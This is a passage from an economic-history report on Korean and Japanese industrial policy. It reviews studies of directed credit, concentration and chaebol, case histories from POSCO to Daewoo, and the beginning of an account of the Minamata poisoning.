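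Subsidised firms survived only slightly more often than others, so the data show little sign of soft budget constraints, under which the state protects favoured firms from failure. Of the subsidised firms operating in 1982, 22.5 percent had gone by 2010, compared with 23.5 percent of the others. However, the data start too late to cover the largest rescue of the period. In August 1972 a presidential decree cancelled the contracts under which firms had borrowed on the informal market and capped the interest on those debts at 8 percent, leaving the lenders to bear the loss. The debts that firms reported came to about 30 percent of domestic credit.

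Choi and Levchenko built a model to estimate whether Korea's industrial drive was worth its cost. In the model, firms learn by producing but cannot borrow enough to expand as fast as would be worthwhile, so cheap loans help them learn sooner. They estimate that Korean welfare would have been 3 to 4 percent lower without the drive, mostly because firms would have learned less. The estimate accounts for business that subsidised firms took from better competitors.

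### Better plants, but money in the wrong ones

An industry can waste much of its investment even as its plants improve. *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy* (Kim, Lee and Shin, 2021) used government records of individual plants from 1967 to 1987 to compare promoted industries in the three provinces with new industrial complexes against unpromoted industries in the other provinces. Output, employment, output per worker and the average plant's total factor productivity all grew faster in the promoted group. But the total factor productivity of the promoted industries as a whole did not rise relative to the others.

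An invented example shows how this can happen. One plant produces 10 units per unit of input and another produces 6. The better plant uses three-quarters of the inputs, so the industry averages 9. Later both plants improve, to 12 and 7, but cheap loans have let the worse plant expand until it uses 60 percent of the inputs. The industry still averages 9, even though the simple average of the two plants has risen from 8 to 9.5.

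To measure such losses, Kim and colleagues looked at how much revenue each plant earned from its labour and capital. If inputs could move freely to their best use, an extra unit would earn about the same everywhere, so large gaps between plants suggest that something is steering inputs to the wrong ones. In their model,

log industry productivity = *A* − (σ/2) × *V*

where *A* depends on the plants' own efficiency, *V* is the variance of the logarithm of revenue per unit of input, and σ measures how easily buyers can switch between plants' products. Kim and colleagues set σ at 3, so if *V* rises by 0.1, the industry loses about 14 percent of its productivity. They calculate that if misallocation in the promoted industries had not worsened relative to the others, productivity there would have been about 40 percent higher in 1980.

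Over the same years, production shifted heavily towards the largest plants. The table gives the share held by the top tenth of plants.

| Share of the top tenth of plants | Promoted, 1968 | Promoted, 1978 | Not promoted, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | 65% | 93% | about 82% |
| Employment | 53% | 81% | about 70% |
| Capital | 65% | 95% | about 83% |

The promoted industries were initially less concentrated than other industries but later became more concentrated than them. Most of the change came from plants that opened during the drive. New plants are normally small, but by 1980 those in promoted industries were about as large as the old ones.

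The 40 percent figure deserves some caution. Plant-level records of capital are missing from 1969 to 1977, so the comparison uses only 1968 and the years from 1978. A new steel mill still running below capacity in 1978 would look like a waste of capital even if it later proved a good investment, and new plants account for about three-quarters of the measured gaps in promoted industries. Misallocation fell after 1979, which could mean that the new government corrected the old one's mistakes or that the mills were running closer to capacity. Kim and colleagues suspect that chaebol affiliates subsidised one another and that officials favoured some groups, but they could not test this because they had no data on who owned the plants.

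Directed credit cannot be the only cause of misallocation. Lee and Shin (2023), in *The Plant-Level View of Korea's Growth Miracle and Slowdown*, found that misallocation across Korean manufacturing fell modestly until 1983 and then rose substantially, after the state had ended its special loan rates.

Choi and Levchenko's results are more favourable partly because they studied different firms. They estimated the effect of credit only on firms that were already operating when the drive began, to avoid counting firms that moved to the southeast because of it. Kim and colleagues found the worst misallocation among plants that opened later. A new company funded by a government, such as Japan's Noetra, is more like those later plants.

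### What the largest firms did to national income

Choi, Levchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Superstars or Supervillains?*, ask most directly whether concentration helped or hurt Korea. They assembled company accounts from 1972 to 2011, a period in which income per person grew nearly twelvefold. The combined share of manufacturing output from the three largest firms in each industry rose from 10.1 percent in 1972 to 28.5 percent in 2011.

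A firm can grow large because it is productive or because it gets cheap capital, and its accounts look different in each case. When a firm becomes more productive, its sales, workforce and investment grow roughly in proportion. A subsidised firm has more capital than its sales would suggest. If a firm has 10 percent of an industry's sales and 10 percent of its capital, the model treats its size as the result of productivity. If its share of capital is 20 percent instead, the model implies a subsidy or some other distortion. The full calculation also adjusts for exports, returns to scale and market power.

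VoxDev's *The role of large firms in South Korea's growth miracle* (2026), a summary by the same economists, reports that the top three firms were on average 2.3 times as productive as others in their industry in 1972 and 8.8 times as productive in 2011. Their subsidies relative to other firms showed no clear long-run trend. Large heavy manufacturers got cheaper capital during the drive, but most of that advantage had disappeared by the 1990s. If the top firms had grown like ordinary firms in their industries, GDP in 2011 would have been 20.8 percent lower, and welfare over the whole period 6.6 percent lower. Samsung Electronics alone accounts for about a third of the effect on GDP. Average markups rose only slightly.

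The paper concludes that Korea's largest firms were "superstars rather than supervillains", but this leaves many questions unanswered for a government choosing whom to fund.

The method counts productivity as the firm's own even if a past subsidy produced it. Choi and Levchenko, who also co-wrote this paper, found that cheap loans in the 1970s made firms more productive for decades. The two results are compatible, but "productivity, not subsidies" therefore describes how the firms looked in later accounts and does not show that they would have become so productive without the loans.

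The model also takes the entry of new firms from the historical record, so if a large group kept a promising rival out of the market, the model leaves out the resulting loss. Markups in the model depend on firms' market shares, so it would also miss the effect of a secret agreement between competitors to keep prices high. When the economists remove the top firms' exceptional growth, they do not reassign those firms' loans to other companies. Their results therefore show what Korea would have lost if Samsung had been an ordinary company, but not what it would have gained by backing two companies like Samsung.

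Overall concentration can rise because concentrated industries grow faster than others. In a manufacturing sector made up of textiles and shipbuilding, for example, the top three firms in each industry might produce 10 percent of textile output and 50 percent of shipbuilding output. If shipbuilding grows from a tenth of manufacturing to four-tenths, the combined measure rises from 14 to 26 percent, although neither industry has become more concentrated. In an earlier version of their paper, Choi, Levchenko and colleagues (2024) attributed 57 percent of Korea's increase to such shifts between industries. The other 43 percent came from rising shares within industries, and about half of that came from changes in which firms made up the top three. So only about 4 points of the 18.4-percentage-point increase came from the same leading firms taking a larger share of their own industries. This counts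 against a simple account in which the state picks a winner that then stays dominant.

### How growth and concentration fit together

These studies look contradictory mainly because they make different comparisons. Suppose a government spends 100 billion won on an industry. If it gives the money to one politically connected firm, national income rises by 130 billion. If it spreads the money over the firms that would use it best, income rises by 150 billion. Suppose the government chooses the connected firm. A study that compares this choice with spending nothing will correctly find a net gain of 30 billion. A study of misallocation, which compares it with the best use of the money, will correctly find a loss of 20 billion. Kim and colleagues similarly think Korea's policy would have done more good without the rise in concentration and misallocation.

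Korea and Japan have already decided to fund domestic AI, so comparing support with no support is of limited use to them. They need to know whether funding several recipients would work better than funding one. None of the Korean studies tests that directly, though the Chinese evidence on dispersed subsidies comes closer.

Concentration also has causes other than cheap finance, and the studies separate them with varying success.

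Economies of scale are the hardest to separate from the effect of cheap credit. Steelmaking and shipbuilding have few firms in most countries, including those where the state never chose the borrowers. Cheap credit helped move Korea into these industries, and their technology then favoured large producers, so finance and scale both contributed to the shift that accounts for 57 percent of the rise. Lane found that costs fell as an industry gained experience, especially in the promoted industries, even after allowing for plant size, but notes that these are correlations. If experience spreads from one firm to others, it need not favour the leader. Choi and Shim (2026), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, found that Korean firms were more likely to adopt modern foreign technology when other local firms had already done so.

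Trade protection seems to explain little of the difference between promoted and other industries. During the drive, import barriers were on average lower for promoted industries' products than for others, though promoted firms also paid lower duties on imported materials. Adding tariffs to Choi and Levchenko's analysis hardly changes their estimate for credit. Protection may still have helped champions charge high prices at home, because even a below-average barrier can keep competitors out. The economist Jong-Wha Lee, whose 1996 study Lane cites, found that more protection was associated with worse productivity in Korean manufacturing.

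Much of the credit went to the family-controlled chaebol, which makes its effect harder to separate from that of belonging to a group. Choi and Levchenko's estimate for credit is almost the same when they account for whether a firm belonged to one of the 30 largest groups, so cheap loans seem to have had an effect of their own. This does not show how the groups used their size. A group with a moderate share in each of twenty industries may have great influence over banks, suppliers and politicians, but it hardly affects a measure based on the top three firms in each industry. The best evidence on the groups comes from what happened when they lost some of their advantages.

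### Competition law and the reforms after 1997

Korea industrialised for two decades without a general competition law. In December 1980 the government that succeeded Park's passed the Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act, which restricted cartels, mergers and the abuse of a dominant position. The government put the Economic Planning Board, the ministry that had drawn up the development plans, in charge of enforcement. Over the next few years it also began to loosen its control of the banks.

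The government did not rely on competition to deal with the drive's excess capacity, however. According to Kim and colleagues, officials often forced firms to merge, which reduced the number of competitors in the years when the new law was meant to protect competition. The law also contained little at first about groups that spread across many industries. An amendment in 1986 banned large groups' affiliates from owning shares in each other directly and limited how much they could invest in other companies. Because credit reform, tariff cuts, forced mergers and the new law came so close together, the effect of the law alone is very difficult to estimate.

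The crisis of 1997 and 1998 brought a sharper break. Several of the largest groups had borrowed many times the value of their equity, and some collapsed when foreign lenders withdrew. In January 1998 the president-elect, Kim Dae-jung, and the heads of leading groups agreed on reforms that required the groups to publish combined accounts, reduce their debts and stop guaranteeing one another's loans. Such guarantees had let weak affiliates borrow on the strength of richer ones, an advantage independent competitors lacked. The government also strengthened the rights of minority shareholders and opened the economy further to foreign investors. Daewoo, one of the largest groups, failed in 1999.

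*Chaebols and Firm Dynamics in Korea* (Aghion, Guriev and Jo, 2021) compares industries that chaebol dominated before the crisis with other industries. After the reforms, the productivity of independent firms rose markedly in the dominated industries relative to the others. More new independent firms entered every industry, and independent firms took out many more patents. The chaebol's markups fell substantially, most of all in the industries they had dominated.

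This is the strongest statistical evidence that the groups had been holding others back. If chaebol markups had reflected only better products and lower costs, they would probably not have fallen most in the industries the groups had dominated. The drive had ended almost twenty years earlier, so the result also fits the prediction that champions keep market power after the original support stops. But by then the groups had other advantages, including loan guarantees and lenders' belief that the state would not let them fail, so the study cannot show how much of their power came from the loans of the 1970s.

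The effects of the reforms are hard to separate from those of the crisis. The crisis may have driven the weakest independent firms out of business, which would raise average productivity even if no surviving firm improved. Interest rates, the exchange rate and the banking system also changed at the same time. Entry rose in all industries, so comparing chaebol-dominated industries with others cannot link the increase to the chaebol's decline. Faster innovation did not restore the growth of the miracle years. *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth* reports that GDP per person of working age grew by 6.1 percent a year from 1992 to 1997 and by 4.3 percent from 2001 to 2006, though growth usually slows as a country catches up with richer ones.

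The fall in chaebol markups is compatible with Choi and colleagues' finding that average markups rose only slightly over forty years. Their average includes many firms outside the groups, and comparing 1972 with 2011 can miss a rise before the crisis and a fall after it. I would not treat the forty-year average as evidence against the study of the groups themselves on what dominant groups could charge.

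### Why the Japanese evidence differs

Researchers studying Japan attribute less of its growth to directed finance and more to domestic competition. Richard Beason and David Weinstein's *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan* (1996) compared 13 broad sectors between 1955 and 1990. They measured support in the form of Japan Development Bank loans, subsidies, tax relief and trade protection. A disproportionate amount went to slow-growing sectors such as mining, while electrical machinery, which grew fastest, received comparatively little. They found no evidence that support raised productivity.

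Their result corrects the popular view that a ministry picked the industries of the future, but it does not show that promotion failed wherever Japan tried it. Governments support declining industries to soften job losses, so aid to coal mines can cancel out the effect of aid to computer makers in a correlation across sectors. The data also cover only thirteen sectors. Computers and chips are grouped with refrigerators under electrical machinery, so even a large effect on chip makers could disappear in the total. Lane compared hundreds of industries before and after a sudden change of policy, which gives the Korean findings on growth a firmer basis.

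In *Competing at Home to Win Abroad* (2001), Mariko Sakakibara and Michael Porter measured rivalry in Japanese industries by how much firms' market shares changed from year to year. They reasoned that shares stay stable when firms collude or when one firm is too strong to challenge. Industries with more movement had larger shares of world exports, and industries with more trade protection had smaller ones. The direction of cause is uncertain, because a booming export industry attracts new firms, which shifts market shares. Still, the result counts against the view that Japan succeeded by sheltering a single champion in each industry.

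The contrast with Korea arises partly because Sakakibara and Porter measured how much market shares moved, while Choi and colleagues measured how large the leaders were. An industry can have three very large firms that constantly take customers from one another. Korea also had some movement in market shares, since newcomers to the top three account for about a fifth of the total rise in concentration.

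Japan also differed from Korea in having a much larger home market, with room for several efficient producers in industries where Korea might support one or two. The American occupation had broken up the *zaibatsu*, the family-controlled groups that dominated Japan's pre-war economy. Japan had a competition law from 1947, although officials often allowed exceptions, while Korea's chaebol developed before the country had one.

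The way money reached firms probably mattered too. In Japan, lenders chose which firms to fund, and large private banks had their own industrial clients, so a new industry could attract several well-financed companies at once. In Korea, officials approved foreign loans one by one, and few firms received them. Chaebol could not own banks, so they depended more on officials for capital than the *zaibatsu* had. No study has tested how much each of these differences contributed, but they suggest that the number of people who can approve a loan affects how many strong firms an industry has, even when the government decides which industries to promote.

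## Case histories of favoured firms in steel, cars, computers and chips

Histories of single firms can show what officials did when a favoured firm missed a target or a rival asked to enter its market, which industry-wide statistics cannot. The Japanese and Korean histories cover a state-owned monopoly, a merger of two market leaders, research shared among competitors and a conglomerate's risky investment in chips.

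### POSCO

Korea's government founded Pohang Iron and Steel, now POSCO, in April 1968 and appointed a former general, Park Tae-joon, to run it. The government wanted an integrated mill, which turns iron ore into finished steel on one site. The Korea Times (2011) reported that an international consortium failed to raise the $100 million needed to start the project. The World Bank also refused to fund it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Empire of steel*, Park recalled the bank's verdict that Korea "was not capable of having an integrated steel mill".

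Japan financed the mill instead, lending about $128 million, roughly three-quarters of the capital, according to The Korea Times. Other accounts give different sums and count part of the money as reparations for colonial rule. A study of the negotiations, *1969년 포항제철 건설비 조달을 위한 한일 교섭 과정과 박태준의 역할*, found that Japanese officials were still advising their prime minister against the project shortly before the two governments' ministers met. Tokyo agreed largely for political reasons. The mill became one of the most successful ever built, but a purely commercial lender would probably have rejected it.

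The government set a capacity target of 1.03 million tonnes a year, according to POSCO's *Ambitious Vision*, and a 1970 law gave POSCO cheap electricity, water and rail transport. POSCO was making about a million tonnes a year by 1973. By 1992 its two steelworks could make roughly 20 million, and in 1998 it overtook Nippon Steel as the world's largest steelmaker. Because POSCO kept meeting its targets, its history cannot show whether the government would have closed a mill that missed them.

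POSCO came under outside control late. The finance ministry and the Korea Development Bank owned it until a first sale of shares in 1988, according to the industry site Steelonthenet. By its own timeline, POSCO introduced outside directors and an external audit system in 1997 and completed its privatisation in October 2000.

POSCO's dominance in Korea outlasted its privatisation in 2000. In 2001 Korea's competition authority fined the company for refusing to sell hot-rolled coil, a semi-finished steel, to a Hyundai company that had begun to compete with it in sheet steel for cars. The Supreme Court overturned the fine in 2007 because the authority had not shown that the refusal harmed competition. POSCO remained Korea's only large maker of steel from iron ore until Hyundai started a blast furnace in 2010. This fits the prediction that champions keep their market power after state support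 ends, although the cost of building a rival mill may explain POSCO's position as much as the old subsidies do.

### The merger that created Nippon Steel

Yawata and Fuji, Japan's two largest steelmakers, had been one company until the American occupation broke it up in 1950. They wanted to reunite, partly to escape the state's control. In 1965 MITI told steelmakers to cut output and delay new furnaces. Sumitomo Metal refused, and gave in only when the ministry signalled it would cut the firm's quota of imported coking coal. The Shashi's *Nippon Steel*, a company history, reports that Yoshihiro Inayama of Yawata resented rules that allowed his firm one new furnace, the same number as much smaller firms. He concluded that a big enough company would no longer be bound by them.

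The state's main contribution was political support. The prime minister backed the merger, and MITI's most senior civil servant was asked to draft the companies' application, as 長田 recounts in *虚構としての経済的単一体（1－2）*. Steelmakers were also an important source of jobs for retired officials. Five of the 13 people who held MITI's top civil service post between 1949 and 1973 later joined large steelmakers. The prospect of such jobs gave officials a motive for leniency, but it does not prove that the steel industry had captured MITI, because the ministry favoured large firms anyway.

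The Fair Trade Commission, which enforced competition law, had five members, four of whom came from ministries or the central bank. Its investigators opposed the merger more strongly than the members did, and the members began meeting without them. Outside the commission, 86 economists signed a statement against the merger in June 1968.

In February 1969 the commission told the companies that the merger might break the law in the markets for rails, tinplate for cans and foundry iron, and that it had doubts about sheet piling. The two firms together made 98 percent of Japan's rails, 96 percent of its sheet piling, 62 percent of its tinplate and 54 percent of its foundry iron, but these products made up only about a tenth of the firms' sales. 長田 argues that the commission had in effect accepted the merger once it narrowed its case to minor products, since the firms could afford to give all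 of them up.

The commission formally recommended in May that the firms abandon the merger, but settled in October. The firms admitted that their original plan was illegal. They transferred rail-rolling equipment to Nippon Kokan and a blast furnace to Kobe Steel, both competitors. Fuji's president refused to give up the Kamaishi works, which made three of the four disputed products. One of the commission's investigators later called the settlement a deception, because the merged firm was teaching other companies to compete with it.

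Other steelmakers mostly supported the merger. Their support should have worried the commission, because rivals would have gained if the merger raised prices but lost if it only cut the new firm's costs. Time's *Japan* reported that some competitors hoped for an end to wild swings in prices. Nissan, which bought steel, objected to the merger.

Fukasawa and Ohashi (2025), in *Investment Dynamics and Merger Policy*, estimated what would have happened without the merger. The merger raised the HHI, a measure of market concentration, from 1,852 to 2,866 among the six integrated steelmakers. But they estimate that it raised steel prices by less than 1 percent on average, because it also cut the merged firm's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more tonne) by about 22 percent. By their estimates, rivals' profits rose by 27 percent, and producers gained about eight times as much as customers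 lost. Without the cost savings, prices would have risen by 3.3 percent and the overall gain would have been close to zero.

The conclusion therefore depends on the savings, which Fukasawa and Ohashi had to infer because they had no direct data on costs. In their model each firm chooses its output independently, which implies

(price − marginal cost) / price = market share / *ε*

where *ε* measures how strongly demand falls when the price rises. Suppose the price is 100 and *ε* is 1.5. A firm with 22.5 percent of the market then has an inferred cost of 85, and a firm with 45 percent has an inferred cost of 70. The logic is that a merged firm without a cost advantage would have cut its output and lost market share. But a firm also keeps its share if its rivals choose not to fight for customers. When Nippon Steel announced a 10 percent cut in output in November 1970, the rest of the industry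 followed, according to The Shashi. The estimate may therefore be too high, though some savings were real. The amount of coke needed per tonne fell from just under 500 kilograms to just over 400.

The settlement had little effect. The firms gave up 1.8 percent of their production facilities, which lowered prices by about 0.25 percent at first. Fukasawa and Ohashi estimate that protecting customers in the long run would have required them to give up about 20 percent, with the largest share going to Kobe Steel, the smallest rival. Nippon Steel's lead shrank anyway, as its share of national output fell from about 36 percent at the merger to 25.5 percent in 1998. This counts against the prediction that a champion stays dominant.

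### A new company for aircraft

Japan also tried to create a new champion. In 1959 the government and private investors founded the Nihon Aircraft Manufacturing Corporation to design, build and sell a passenger plane, the YS-11. By 1967 the state had supplied 54 percent of its capital. Six established manufacturers held shares and made the parts.

Shimamoto (2021), in *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*, blames the failure on how the government divided the work. The new company controlled the design, so the manufacturers had no reason to find out what airlines wanted. The sales department opened in 1963, after the first flight, with ten employees. The company also paid the manufacturers their costs plus a percentage as profit, so cutting costs reduced their profit. At 5 percent, for example, a manufacturer would earn 5 on a wing that cost 100 to make, but only 4 if it cut the cost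 to 80.

By the 1969 financial year, accumulated losses exceeded the company's capital by 8.6 billion yen. It lost another 14.5 billion yen the following year. The manufacturers said they had only followed instructions and that the government should pay. Japan then gave up developing airliners on its own and made parts for Boeing. Six strong firms took part and none competed, so a measure of concentration that counts participants would have missed the problem. Noetra is also a new company, so its contracts may matter as much as the number of firms behind it.

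### Attempts to limit the number of rivals

In May 1961 MITI proposed to sort carmakers into three groups of two or three firms each, one for mass-produced cars, one for sports and luxury cars, and one for minicars. The next year an advisory committee recommended that carmakers merge before Japan opened its market to imports, and that the state fund those that could benefit from scale. According to Toyota's *Liberalization of Car Imports*, most firms preferred to grow on their own. They built new factories and cut prices by about 10 percent in 1963 and 1964. Imports still made up less than 3 percent of the market shortly before the government opened the market to them in October 1965.

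Honda made only motorcycles when MITI announced its plan. The motoring site WapCar, in *This tiny Honda S360 is founder Soichiro's middle finger to Japan's MITI*, reports that the plan would have kept the firm out of cars. Honda began selling a small truck and a sports car in 1963. MITI's bill to promote consolidation never passed parliament, and the ministry never obtained the power to stop Honda. The firm therefore broke no law, though the story is often told as one of a founder who defied the state. Ten large vehicle makers were still competing in 1966, when they built nearly 2.3 million cars and trucks, according to Time's *Japan Into Third Place*.

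MITI could threaten Sumitomo's coal supply, but it had less to withhold from carmakers, which received far less state money than steelmakers did (Genther 1990, *A History of Japan's Government-Business Relationship*). The government did protect carmakers from imports and control foreign investment. The case therefore supports competition between domestic firms behind a temporary barrier, but it offers little evidence of how those firms would have done without one.

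MITI tried to keep firms out of petrochemicals but attracted more of them. From 1967 it approved new ethylene plants only if they could make 300,000 tonnes a year, up from 40,000 in 1960. Established producers welcomed the rule because they expected it to deter newcomers. But any firm that promised a big enough plant could apply, and MITI's demand forecasts were too optimistic to justify turning applicants down. Firms built larger plants than they otherwise would have, and when demand fell in the 1970s they formed cartels to cut capacity.

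### Japan's computer programmes

In 1960 MITI proposed a single state-sponsored computer company, partly because the finance ministry disliked paying large sums to several firms and one company would be easier to justify. The manufacturers objected, and MITI split the plan. It helped with sales and research but left production to competing firms.

Seven manufacturers founded the Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC) in 1961, under MITI's guidance, to help sell their computers. IBM rented out its machines and could wait years for its money, but Japanese makers could not afford to. JECC used cheap loans from the Japan Development Bank to buy their computers and rent them to users, so makers received their money at once. When a customer returned a machine, the maker had to buy it back at its remaining book value, even if it was obsolete. Makers therefore still had a reason to build computers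 that customers would keep.

The state also held back IBM. MITI persuaded it to license its patents to Japanese firms and to delay production in Japan by two years. Public bodies gave priority to domestic machines. Foreign computers made up 79 percent of deliveries by value in 1961. Japanese computers outsold them from 1968, according to Shimamoto, although IBM's Japanese subsidiary still had the largest installed base in 1970, at 32 percent.

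Research support went through a series of programmes:

| Programme | Firms | State money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FONTAC, 1962–64 | Fujitsu, Oki, NEC | Up to 350 million yen | A large computer that never went on sale, and technology the firms reused |
| Paired makers, 1972–76 | Fujitsu with Hitachi, NEC with Toshiba, Mitsubishi with Oki | 34.1 billion yen planned for the first three years | Three new series of mainframe computers |
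| VLSI, 1976–80 | Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC, Toshiba | About 30 billion yen of roughly 70 billion | Better chip-making methods and about 1,000 patents |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Eight electronics firms and a new institute | About 54 billion yen, nearly the whole cost | Experimental computers that found few users |

The pairs were another compromise with the finance ministry, which again wanted fewer recipients. Japan fully opened its computer market in April 1976, and the foreign takeover that some observers had feared did not happen.

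VLSI stands for very-large-scale integration, or putting very many transistors on one chip. The five firms shared a laboratory for basic problems such as drawing finer circuits, but did most of the work separately. By the early 1980s Japanese firms led the world market for the newest memory chips. It is uncertain how much the project contributed to this, because the firms were also investing heavily on their own. Scott Callon's *Divided Sun* (1995) describes rivalry and mistrust inside the project. That may have limited how much knowledge the firms shared, but it also left five companies competing to reach the market first.

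The Fifth Generation project aimed at artificial intelligence. Its researchers built computers with many processors working in parallel to draw logical conclusions from stored facts. Meanwhile, ordinary computers became faster and cheaper, and industry found little use for the special machines. MITI eventually offered the software free to anyone. The companies had paid more than half the cost of the VLSI project, but for the Fifth Generation they lent researchers and refused to share the cost.

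The comparison gives limited support to the view that a government should fund only what firms will help pay for, because the Fifth Generation was a much riskier project and firms had good reason to hold back from it. MITI could at least tell from their refusal that they expected no product soon. Participants kept their own businesses and competing products, unlike those in the aircraft company, so they lost little when the project failed.

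### Samsung's move into memory chips

Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, announced in February 1983 that the group would make DRAM, the main type of working memory in computers. Samsung licensed a design from the American firm Micron and had working chips by the end of the year. Prices collapsed in 1985, but Samsung kept building factories while the chip business lost money. The group covered the losses by borrowing and drawing on its other companies until prices recovered. A 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan also helped by raising the price of Japanese chips.

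The state's largest direct contribution to research came after Samsung had entered the market. From 1986 to 1989, a government laboratory worked with Samsung, Goldstar (now LG) and Hyundai on a four-megabit memory chip. Linsu Kim's *Imitation to Innovation* (1997) puts the cost at $110 million, of which the government paid 57 percent. Officials supported all three companies rather than choosing one, and the three kept competing in production.

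The rest of the money came from Samsung, but it too depended partly on state support. The group had grown large under import protection and a state-controlled banking system, and chip makers also received tax breaks and low-interest loans. Earlier support had made the group rich enough to take a risk that few private lenders would have financed alone. Nobody can say precisely how much was due to the state, because the group's earlier profits depended on both its skill and its privileges.

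The history of Hynix complicates the case against rescues. In 1999 the government pressed LG to sell its chip business to Hyundai. The combined firm, later called Hynix, nearly collapsed in 2001, and creditors that included state-owned banks rescued it. The United States and the European Union imposed duties on its chips, arguing that the rescue was a subsidy. Hynix survived and, as SK Hynix, became one of the world's largest memory makers. Its creditors behaved much as the theory of the soft budget constraint predicts, but they also saved Samsung's only large domestic rival in memory chips.

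### Hanbo, Daewoo and the timing of withdrawal

Hanbo, a mid-sized chaebol, began building a steel mill at Dangjin in the early 1990s. The expected cost roughly doubled, but the banks kept lending. When they stopped in January 1997, the steel company failed with debts of about 5 trillion won. Courts later convicted Hanbo's founder of bribing politicians and bankers.

The banks' behaviour partly fits Dewatripont and Maskin's model, since an unfinished mill is worth little and each new loan offered some hope of recovering the earlier ones. But several banks had lent to Hanbo, and in the model, splitting the funding among lenders should have made it easier to refuse further loans. Bribery and political pressure can make separate lenders act like one. Hyundai bought the mill, at Dangjin, in 2004 and later built blast furnaces there, becoming POSCO's first domestic rival in blast-furnace steelmaking.

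Daewoo was far larger. During the heavy industry drive, the government pressed it to take over struggling firms, including a half-built shipyard, and supported it with cheap credit. A group that solves a government's problems this way gains a claim on that government's help. In 1989 the state helped rescue the shipyard.

After the 1997 crisis, other large groups began to cut their debts, but Daewoo increased its borrowing by about 40 percent in 1998, largely by selling bonds. Many investors assumed the government would not let it fail. Regulators began to limit how much of a single group's debt financial institutions could hold, but Daewoo survived until August 1999, when creditors took over twelve of its companies. The group owed at least 60 trillion won, and investigators found enormous accounting fraud. Its founder lost control of the group, but public money covered part of the lenders'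 losses.

The shipyard stayed open with the state-owned Korea Development Bank as its largest shareholder. It needed further rescues in 2015 and 2017, after managers were found to have hidden trillions of won in losses. The bank had voting rights, access to information and a great deal to lose, but it failed to detect the fraud, or at least to stop it. Private owners took control only in 2023.

In both collapses the state withdrew support too late to prevent large losses. But Korean governments could cut off a big group. In 1985 the government directed creditors to dismantle Kukje, one of the country's largest. Kukje was heavily in debt, though many Koreans believed that its chairman had offended the president by giving too little to the president's favoured causes. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1993 that the government had acted unconstitutionally. A credible threat to withdraw support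 improves a firm's performance only if the firm expects to lose support for performing poorly, and other groups learned from Kukje's break-up to stay on good terms with the president.

### Whether exports took the place of competition at home

Amsden credits exports with keeping Korea's favoured firms efficient, as do Kim and Cho. Samsung's chip business is the clearest support for this view. Korea bought few memory chips in the 1980s, so Samsung had to sell most of its output abroad at world prices and could not recover its losses from captive customers.

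Steel is a weaker example. Foreign buyers could choose among many suppliers, and the export price of Japanese steel was close to the price in Antwerp, then a centre of the world steel trade. In Japan, imports held only 0.2 percent of the market, even after the country agreed to halve its tariff. Exporting gave the steelmakers a reason to cut costs, but it did little to stop them from charging Japanese customers more than foreign ones.

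Exports are also a slow test of a firm. Hanbo had not finished its mill, so it had few foreign sales to judge. The YS-11 sold badly abroad, where Japan's government had no influence over airlines, but the company kept building planes as its losses grew. Daewoo was one of Korea's largest exporters until shortly before it collapsed. Its sales showed that foreigners would buy its cars and ships at the prices it offered, but not that those prices covered its costs and debt interest.

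Japanese carmakers cut prices and redesigned their cars in the early 1960s, when they exported relatively little, because they expected the government to open the market to imports. They were also competing with each other, so the expected imports were not the only reason for these changes. A government that cannot support several champions can still put pressure on one by setting a date for the end of protection, provided the firm believes the government will keep to it.

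### What case histories leave out

Historians write about POSCO and Samsung because they became famous, and about Daewoo because it failed spectacularly. Suppose a government supports 20 firms. Four become world leaders, two collapse in scandal and 14 survive without ever repaying the help. If historians study only the first six, two-thirds of their cases are successes, while the true rate is one in five. To correct this error, a researcher would need the ministry's full list of recipients, and ideally the firms it rejected, rather than more case histories of famous firms.

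The verdict on a firm also depends on when its history is written. A 1995 book about Daewoo would have described a triumph, and a 2002 book about Hynix would have described a waste of public money. A single case history also can't show what would have happened if the government had acted differently. If MITI had merged the carmakers, Japan might have lost Honda's cars, or it might have gained two more firms as strong as Toyota.

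Successful firms also help write their own histories. In a famous story about POSCO, Park Tae-joon's foreign backers had let him down, and he was stopping in Hawaii when he thought of using Japanese reparations to pay for the mill. The study of the 1969 negotiations confirms that Park did important work behind the scenes, but concludes that much of the Hawaii story was invented later.

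## Official inquiries into safety failures in promoted industries

Investigators and courts in Japan and Korea have examined mercury poisoning at Minamata, the Fukushima nuclear accident, forged safety certificates in Korean reactors and the sinking of the ferry *Sewol*. Japan promoted its chemical industry, and both states promoted nuclear power. Korea never promoted the *Sewol*'s owner, so that case helps separate the effects of promotion from other causes of weak oversight.

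### Minamata

The chemical company Chisso ran a factory at Minamata, on the southern Japanese island of Kyushu. The factory used a mercury catalyst to make acetaldehyde, a raw material for plastics, and released the waste into the sea. MITI was promoting the plastics industry, and Chisso was Japan's main maker of octanol, which is used to make the chemicals that soften plastic. MITI could also have ordered Chisso to clean up its waste, so the same ministry was responsible for both promoting production and controlling pollution.

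On 1 May 1956 a factory doctor told the local health centre about patients with an unexplained brain disorder. By January 1957 doctors had identified 54 patients, 17 of whom had died, according to the case summary in *Xs v. Japan and Kumamoto Prefecture*. Investigators already suspected fish and shellfish from the bay. The prefecture advised people not to eat them and asked fishermen to stop work voluntarily, but did not ban fishing. In 1958 the health ministry announced that the poison probably came from a factory in the town. MITI wanted the health ministry to say nothing definite until the poison had been identified.

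Chisso soon had better evidence than anyone else that its waste caused Minamata disease. In 1959, as Kumamoto University was announcing its theory that organic mercury was the cause, the factory doctor Hajime Hosokawa fed cats waste from the acetaldehyde unit. They developed the same symptoms, according to India Environment Portal's *Chronology of a nightmare* (1997). The physician Masazumi Harada writes in *Minamata disease* that Hosokawa's findings were suppressed. Unions and the chamber of commerce said the theory blaming the factory was a fabrication.

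The health ministry's research group also concluded in 1959 that organic mercury was to blame. Hayato Ikeda, the MITI minister and a future prime minister, objected in cabinet that it was too early to blame the factory, and the health ministry dissolved the group. A new committee under another agency met four times and lapsed. MITI surveyed waste from other factories that used the same process, but kept the survey secret.

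MITI put some pressure on Chisso, telling it to close one waste outlet and install treatment equipment quickly. Chisso complied, but *Minamata as a Window on Modern Japan* explains that the equipment did not remove mercury. Chisso also made small "sympathy payments" to patients, who had to give up any further claims. Many people assumed the problem was over. The factory's acetaldehyde output peaked in 1960.

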